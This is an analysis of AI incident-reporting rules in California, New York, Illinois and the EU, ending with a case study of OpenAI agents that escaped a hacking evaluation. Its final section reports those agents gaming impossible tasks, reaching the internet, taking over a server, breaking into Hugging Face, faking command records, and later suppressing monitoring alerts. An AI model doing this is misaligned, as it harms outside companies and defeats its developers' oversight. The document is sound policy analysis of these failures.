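Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for good results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The states will therefore learn of deception only when a developer detects it, and the most successful deception is the least likely to be reported.

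The deception entry in SB 53 sets a low notification threshold, but only for a small class of events. Some accounts of the law omit it. Davis Wright Tremaine's 2025 summary lists only the other three entries, which makes the California law look as if it requires nothing until harm has occurred.

### Who reports, how soon and what the notice contains

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
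| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts it | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
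| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| What the notice covers | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same four items | The first three items, though the state's reporting system must also cover internal use |
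| New information after the notice | The developer may amend the report | The developer may amend the report | The developer may amend the report |
| Incidents involving less powerful general-purpose models | Reporting encouraged | No provision | Reporting encouraged |

The deadlines differ in length and can also start at different moments. Suppose that on 1 March a developer's staff notice that a model may have falsified its activity logs. By 4 March they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that it did so to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On 18 March a full review confirms it. Illinois's deadline would be 7 March. California's would be 19 March if forming a reasonable belief counts as having "discovered" the incident, but 2 April if discovery requires confirmation.

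SB 53 does not define discovery. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a news report on the New York law, describes California's rule as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, a developer could delay its report by investigating slowly.

New York's rule is ambiguous about when the reporting deadline starts. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer could argue that this lets it wait for its own determination. The legislature presumably meant the earlier date, since the reference to reasonable belief would otherwise have no effect. The two triggers may be left over from negotiations. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description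 of the agreement that counts from the determination, while the sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), emphasizes reasonable belief. Illinois avoided the problem by using only reasonable belief.

Under the 24-hour rule, which is the same in all three states, a developer must warn whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily the office that collects incident reports. The rule applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet that definition. If criminals steal a model's weights and appear to be days away from using them in an attack, the theft is not a critical safety incident because nobody has yet been injured. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but the rule would not require it to.

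Every frontier developer must report incidents, including one that has only begun to train a model above the computing threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary limits California's duty to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack has no such limit. In New York and Illinois, however, only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

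These laws will cover more companies over time. Crowell counts only a handful of models above the computing threshold in mid-2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model generally has no duty to report, even if the product turns out to be dangerous. Matias and Zhang object that developers often cannot see what happens to models whose weights anyone can download. They want reporting duties to extend to companies that deploy models, and to take account of how independently a system acts and which tools it can use, as well as the computing power used in training. As an example of what a computing threshold can miss, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it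 spreads.

That proposal is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it would bring in many more reports, from companies with less expertise. This would weaken the argument that officials can read every notice closely because there are so few developers. Limiting the duty to listed events involving highly autonomous systems would keep the number of reports lower.

The notices will contain little detail. None of the statutes requires a developer to identify the version of the model, explain the cause, preserve logs or confirm that the danger is over. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can comply by sending a few sentences and no follow-up. That is enough for a first notice, but shipowners must follow theirs with a written report.

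Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but they are a poor substitute for incident reports because they describe the developer's general view of its risks. The state might not learn about an escape in the second week of a quarter until the thirteenth week, and the developer might not mention it at all.

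### New York's reporting office

New York's new office must set up a reporting portal or similar system that both developers and the public can use. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If a developer's model broke into another company's systems, that company could therefore report the attack, but officials might not read the report.

The office, which Matias and Zhang call DIGIT, is still small. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to a local radio report from the same week, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), developers would have to register with the state starting in November. Developers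 will pay the office's costs, so it need not compete with other state spending for money. Registration also gives officials a named contact at each large developer, whom they can ask when a notice is too short to understand.

Illinois has a similar registration system. Its law does not require large developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits until 2028, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes most of the law's operational requirements as starting by then. The statute sets no such delay for the duty to report incidents.

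### How the states came to require harm

The injury conditions were late additions. In July 2025, the California and New York bills would both have required a report when someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or when a model caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

New York's bill went further, defining a "safety incident" to include an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if it harmed nobody, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The sponsors' memorandum, on the New York State Senate's website, gave the examples of a criminal stealing a dangerous model and a model behaving dangerously. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains that developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

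California's legislators then amended their bill. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the final version, says new amendments added the words "death or bodily injury", and the California State Assembly's committee analysis of September 2025 includes them. Under this wording, developers had to report stolen weights only if someone was killed or injured. The final bill also lowered the number of deaths in its definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. The injury requirement matters far more for early warning than the lower death threshold, because thefts of weights are likely to be much more common than disasters that kill between 50 and 100 people.

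In December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing most of New York's bill with California's language, including the 15-day deadline. Route Fifty describes a near-stalemate in which she treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators were unwilling to weaken the bill that much. The two sides settled on a version largely modelled on California's law, but with a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief standard.

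Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, the enactment date in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. New York governors often use this procedure, known as a chapter amendment, to avoid a veto. The amendments that became law in March 2026 repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one, so some descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date. Matias and Zhang, writing in October 2026, still describe it as including regular audits and conditions on deployment, which the amended text does not contain.

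| | New York's 2025 bill | The amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Critical harm, or an event showing an increased risk of it | California's four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Limits on release | A ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Largest fines | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million and $3 million |
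| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A dedicated office with power to make rules |

The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline in their original bill but accepted California's definition, which far fewer events would meet. The New York State Senate's announcement correctly presents the deadline as a protection that California lacks, but the original bill would have brought New York many more warnings. The new office is a more substantial gain than the deadline, because its staff can specialise and it can make rules.

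Illinois copied California's notification threshold in 2026, so amendments to one California bill have now set the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template that is becoming a common model for the states.

### The case for these laws

A common template lets a developer use one test to decide whether an event is reportable in all three states and prepare a single description for every recipient. Once the New York and Illinois deadlines apply, California's 15-day deadline will save little work, because a developer reporting in all three states will already have written a notice by the third day. The laws' modest scope also helped them pass. Illinois's House approved SB 315 unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell.

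John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good reason to prefer reporting to detailed technical requirements, but it does not support a high notification threshold. A duty to report stolen weights would give legislators better information for later rules without telling developers how to build or test a model.

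In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators who act too early may entrench poor policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them, and public bodies check.

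The definition of a critical safety incident is poorly suited to gathering evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. The three states would require a report of such an event only if it had injured someone, caused a catastrophe or involved a specific kind of deception. In SB 53's findings, the legislature describes timely reports as essential for keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but most emerging risks have not yet injured anyone.

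The Carnegie report treats the law as a first step. It says that how officials sort incident information is one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years, and it urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better sorting will help only with the events that developers report. Matias and Zhang note that AI incident reports have no agreed standards, and they recommend systems that make reporting cheaper. Agreed standards and cheaper reporting could both encourage voluntary notices. But a company that volunteers a notice about a harmless event cannot be sure that it will be confidential, because the public-records exemptions refer to reports of critical safety incidents.

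New York can do the most without a new statute. The law lets its office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and it lists information reported after a critical safety incident as an example. The office could therefore ask for follow-up reports. It might also try to require notice of stolen weights, though a developer could object that the legislature had already chosen which events developers must report.

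California requires a narrower review of its law than New York or Illinois. Starting in January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual reports starting in 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same starting in 2029.

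### Why a 72-hour deadline brings few early warnings

A deadline starts only once an event meets the notification threshold. After weights are stolen, an injury could take far longer to occur than either deadline allows for reporting.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer discovers the theft five days later. The thieves spend months adapting the model, and on day 240 they use it in an attack that injures several people. On day 250 the developer has enough evidence to connect the attack to its stolen model.

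| Rule | Day on which the notice is due |
|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours, but only after an injury (New York and Illinois) | 253 |
| Report within 15 days, but only after an injury (California) | 265 |
| Report any theft of weights within 15 days | 20 |

The dates are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them. Cutting California's deadline to 72 hours brings the notice forward by 12 days. Removing the injury condition and keeping the longer deadline brings it forward by 245 days, early enough for officials to warn likely targets or help find the thieves.

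The reasonable-belief standard does not solve this problem either, because the developer must still believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. For stolen weights, this means the theft must already have led to a death or an injury. If the developer never connects the theft to such harm, New York and Illinois will receive no notice of it under this entry, even if the developer has been certain of the theft since the fifth day.

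## What the European Union requires developers to report

A developer that follows the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice would report a theft of model weights within five days of discovering it, even if nobody was injured. The AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, is harder to apply to such a theft because it defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI system, and model weights alone are not an AI system.

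### Two reporting duties in one Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the products that companies build from models and other software. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws.

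A company that places such a model on the market must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, list what a report must contain, or require a follow-up.

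Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, within 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The EU has delayed its main rules on high-risk systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), so Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. Developers of frontier models therefore cannot assume that its examples apply to them.

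### How the definition of a serious incident fits models

Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
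- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European definition is wider than the American one. A single serious illness is enough, serious property damage counts even if it is well below $1 billion, and a breach of someone's rights counts even without physical harm. The word "indirectly" also covers cases where a person acted on a model's output.

However, the list includes only events that have already happened. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to such harm. Legislators dropped those words during negotiations, so the definition no longer covers near misses. California's legislators made a similar change four years later when they added the injury condition to SB 53.

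The reference to an AI system causes a separate difficulty when a model's weights are stolen. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, a model is a component of a system and becomes a system only when a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, or a model that a developer has connected to tools and set to work on a task, is probably a system. But a thief who copies a file of weights from storage has not made any AI system malfunction, and the theft may not lead to anything on the list.

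Even on the narrow reading, Article 55 is useful because it makes a developer report when a product built on its model hurts someone. The fact that legislators imposed the duty on model developers therefore does not prove that it covers incidents involving a model alone. The recitals give better support for that broader reading. They refer to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", so legislators evidently had more than finished products in mind. But even this wording depends on Article 3 for the meaning of "serious incident".

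### The Code's deadlines

The Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, covers the most capable models. A company that signs the Code agrees to send an initial report by a deadline that depends on what its model helped to cause.

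| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report | What must already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The disruption, but no injury |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | The breach, but no injury or financial loss |
| A death | 10 days | The death |
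| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | The harm or the infringement |

Three of these deadlines match Article 73. The drafters added the five-day deadline for breaches, which has no counterpart in Article 73 or in the Article 3 definition.

The Code lowers the standard of certainty only for causation. A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, but the harm must have actually occurred. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois applies to the whole question of whether an incident has occurred.

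Each deadline starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If a water company's control system fails on 1 March and the developer learns on 20 March that an agent running on its model caused the failure, the report is due two days later, on 22 March. The wording is less clear if the developer already suspected a link on 10 March. Suspicion was enough to require a report, but the developer could argue that it was not yet aware of its model's involvement and that the two days had not begun. Waiting would still be risky, because the Act requires reports without undue delay.

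A developer could also delay becoming aware of an incident by not looking for one. The Code therefore has signatories check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. None of the three American statutes requires such a search, which should help most with models built into other companies' products. Signatories must also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities.

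### Whether a breach counts when nobody is hurt

Read by itself, the five-day entry clearly covers a breach that injures nobody. The Code's glossary defines the theft of weights, which it calls "(self-)exfiltration", as access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Access therefore counts even without proof that the weights were transferred.

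But the same glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording wherever the two conflict. "Serious incident" is one of the terms that the Act defines, and its definition does not mention cybersecurity. This leaves two readings of the five-day entry:

- It adds a kind of reportable event, so a signatory must report any serious breach.
- It only sets a deadline for breaches that are already serious incidents under the Act, because they also led to one of the four listed results.

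The narrow reading is possible because the entry would still have an effect under it. For example, a company would have to report a cyberattack that seriously damaged property within 5 days instead of 15. But the broad reading is better. The drafters expressly named the theft of weights, which rarely causes immediate damage of the listed kinds. The Code also has an interpretation rule under which signatories read its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still argue for the narrow reading, but the Commission could rule it out with a sentence of guidance.

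Some breaches also meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident because they affect fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. If an agent breaks into a company and copies its customer records, the intrusion may lead to an infringement of data-protection law, and the incident would then be serious even if no one was injured. This depends on what the agent finds, so an intrusion into a server full of public software might not qualify.

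The Code does not define a "serious" breach either. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test. One developer might call that serious because the model attacked outsiders without permission, while another might call it minor if the model took nothing. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, so developers have some leeway.

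### What the reports contain

The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. what material exists to show the model's part in it;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do;
7. what the developer recommends that the authorities do.

A signatory gives this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. The report takes more work to write than the few sentences an American state requires, but it gives officials the name of the model, an account of the events and a suggested response.

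While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It also adds any related patterns the signatory noticed while monitoring the model.

Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its model has carried out a serious cyberattack. Its initial report is due by 6 March. If it waits the full four weeks between reports, it submits intermediate reports on 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

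An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer is the first to judge whether it has done this. Declaring an incident resolved early would end the monthly reports, but it would also bring forward the deadline for explaining the root cause, so the developer would gain little.

The Code also requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of their own serious incidents and keep the documentation for at least five years. According to one recital, the reason to keep records from the start is that information about the lead-up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer notices it. However, the reporting commitment lets developers decide which logs to collect. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance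 research group GovAI, points out that EU law also doesn't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### What binds signatories and what binds everyone

Only signatories have agreed to the deadlines in days, the seven points, the monthly updates, the root-cause analysis and the search of outside sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. It might argue that taking three weeks to report a complicated breach was not an undue delay, and the Commission would have to judge that case on its facts.

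The Code remains voluntary even for companies that sign it, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically break the Act, but it can no longer point to the Code as evidence that it reported on time. The Commission also encouraged a common format by publishing a reporting template in November 2025 whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

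The duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

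The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If hundreds of models were covered, officials might no longer be able to read every report closely.

### Incidents that the Act may miss

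Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents, so Europe is partly relying on luck. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a training firm's website, doubts that the Act required the report OpenAI filed on the breach. Both positions imply that a developer could have a dangerous incident and no clear duty to report it. The Act's wording supports that concern, because whether an incident must be reported can depend on facts that have little to do with how dangerous the model was.

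One such fact is whether the model is on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not "testing in real world conditions". A model that escapes from a closed test into the real world fits neither description well, because its developer never meant to test it there. The exclusion is awkward for incident reporting because a new model is most likely to surprise its developer during testing.

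OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The recitals partly support this. They exempt a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might therefore be covered, while an experimental model that the company plans to discard might not.

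The Code is broader, since signatories agree to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But a company that abandons a model after an incident in testing can argue that the model never came under the Act. Companies that decide a model is too dangerous to release would then have the weakest duty to report what it did. The developer would have a much clearer duty if a released model was also involved in the incident, even if the unreleased model caused most of the damage.

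Whether the rules cover an incident also depends on what the model happens to reach. Suppose two copies of an agent escape from their tests through the same flaw. One reaches an empty server, and the other reaches a hospital's network and endangers a patient's life. If the patient suffers serious harm, the second escape is clearly a serious incident. The first might not be, although it revealed the same flaw and might have happened months earlier.

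### What varying the deadline achieves

Because its deadlines vary by the kind of harm, the Code can require faster reports where officials can act on them quickly. If a model has damaged part of the electricity grid, a report within two days may let other operators protect themselves. Harm to mental health may take weeks to connect to a chatbot, so a two-day deadline would produce many reports with little information. The longer deadlines give developers time to write a useful account, but the duty to report without undue delay still discourages them from waiting until day 15 if they have the facts on day two.

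However, the kind of harm is only a rough guide to urgency. If a chatbot's medical advice has killed one user and it is still giving the same advice to others, ten days is a long time to wait for a report. The American states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger suits such a case better. The Code's entry on infrastructure also requires the disruption to be irreversible, so a two-day power cut that engineers fully repair might not qualify, although the attack that caused it could still count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

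The European and American rules cover different warning signs.

| Event | Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies a model's weights and injures nobody | Report within 5 days, on the broad reading | No report |
| A model breaks into another company's servers during a test and injures nobody | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that qualifies |
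| A model falsifies its activity logs to escape monitoring, and staff catch it | No report | Report, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model gets out of its test environment, and staff stop it before it reaches any other system | Probably no report | No report, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that qualifies |

The Code includes deception as a risk that developers should assess, but does not make it a reason to send an incident report. A near miss has no deadline because nothing on the list has happened. The Code's reporting commitment mentions near misses only once, in the item on patterns for the final report, so developers have to report data on near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident that did occur. A near miss might also prompt a signatory to reassess its model and tell the AI Office the result, but this general risk review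 would have no fixed deadline tied to the event.

Suppose staff stop a model's escape in March, and the same flaw leads to a serious injury on 1 September. If the developer learns of its model's role that day and resolves the incident on 1 November, the final report is due on 31 December. The AI Office could first hear about the March escape in that report, nine months later, when it is too late to ask whether the developer had fixed the flaw before the injury.

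GovAI recommends that governments extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would address the two largest gaps in the EU's rules, though covering near misses would require an amendment to Article 3 or a voluntary commitment beyond the Act. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) similarly argues that companies need a way to handle misbehaviour below the Act's threshold, and gives an OpenAI episode involving a wiki as an example.

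According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about their recent incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The first question suggests that incident reports had not given the Commission a full count.

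## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident under current law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was injured, and California, the only American state with an incident-reporting law in force, did not require a report. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then chose to disclose its role.

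### From the first warning signs to disclosure

The trouble began in May, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access around then, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not understand their significance.

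On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator rights over the same server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the server down and fixed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

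The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks a model to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a new route to the internet on 8 July and set up another message board.

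Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown flaws and login details they had found exposed online. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

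When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it said the agents had wanted the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The attack was pointless even for that purpose, because OpenAI's scoring software did not run the check the agents were trying to fool.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led OpenAI staff to the agents. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. If Hugging Face had kept poorer records,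 OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The facts come closest to the law's provision on loss of control, because hundreds of agents left their test environment and attacked another company without their developer's knowledge. That provision did not apply because it also requires a death or bodily injury.

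The entry on stolen or altered model weights has the same injury condition, and the entry on catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The entry on deception is harder to rule out because it doesn't require harm. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests for deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

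Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the record of some of their own commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. A lawyer could argue that these agents deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring, and that a swarm able to hide its actions while attacking other companies materially increases catastrophic risk.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, all the faked records the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Second, wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. It is doubtful that cheating a scorer amounts to subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring". Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but Snow stated it sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published this evidence. SB 53 also gave Cal OES no power to demand the transcripts.

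A later episode fits the deception entry better because the agents' actions were aimed at the monitoring itself. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

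### How early a notice could have come

OpenAI disclosed the breach a day after linking it to its agents, sooner than any of the state deadlines would have required, so a legal duty to report the breach would have given officials little extra time. A duty to report the earlier losses of control would have given them much more. Neither the breach nor those earlier incidents injured anyone.

| What OpenAI staff had found | Date | Notice due within 72 hours | Notice due within 15 days |
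|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents scanning the internal network during an evaluation | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of the package server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Agents probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

A short deadline matters a good deal once a law covers events that come before the harm. The breach began on 11 July. Without the injury condition, all three earlier discoveries could have led to a notice before that date under a 72-hour deadline, but only the discovery in May would have done so under California's 15-day deadline.

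The table assumes that staff would have recognised each discovery as a loss of control, but they might not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the people who saw no need to stop the evaluation on 27 June might also have seen no need to file a report. A list of reportable events would at least have made someone ask whether one was required. An official who received a notice on 8 July could have asked why the evaluations had already resumed, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

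### The same facts under other laws

New York and Illinois use California's definition, so their laws would have treated the breach the same way if they had been in force. If the deception entry did apply, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report under those laws, instead of 15 days under California's.

| Law or code | Status in July 2026 | Was the breach reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, unless the faked records met the deception entry |
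| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same result as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same result as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Uncertain |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed by OpenAI | Yes, if a serious cybersecurity breach counts without further harm |

Bastians and Herbosch recount that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, the company had five days from learning of its models' involvement, so the deadline was 25 July. An intrusion this deep into another company's systems is serious by any ordinary standard.

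Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Under the Act alone, the breach could be a serious incident if these datasets contained personal data, but it probably would not be one on that ground if they held only test material.

The case that the Act applied is stronger because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the market. Only about one in twenty agents ran on it, but one of those agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

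### The inquiry that OpenAI agreed to

No American incident law required an investigation either. The most detailed outside account comes from an inquiry that OpenAI invited. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and took no payment for the work.

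The agreement limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had received;
- what the agents did, in order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how they worked together;
- whether the nature of the evaluation contributed.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from that week.

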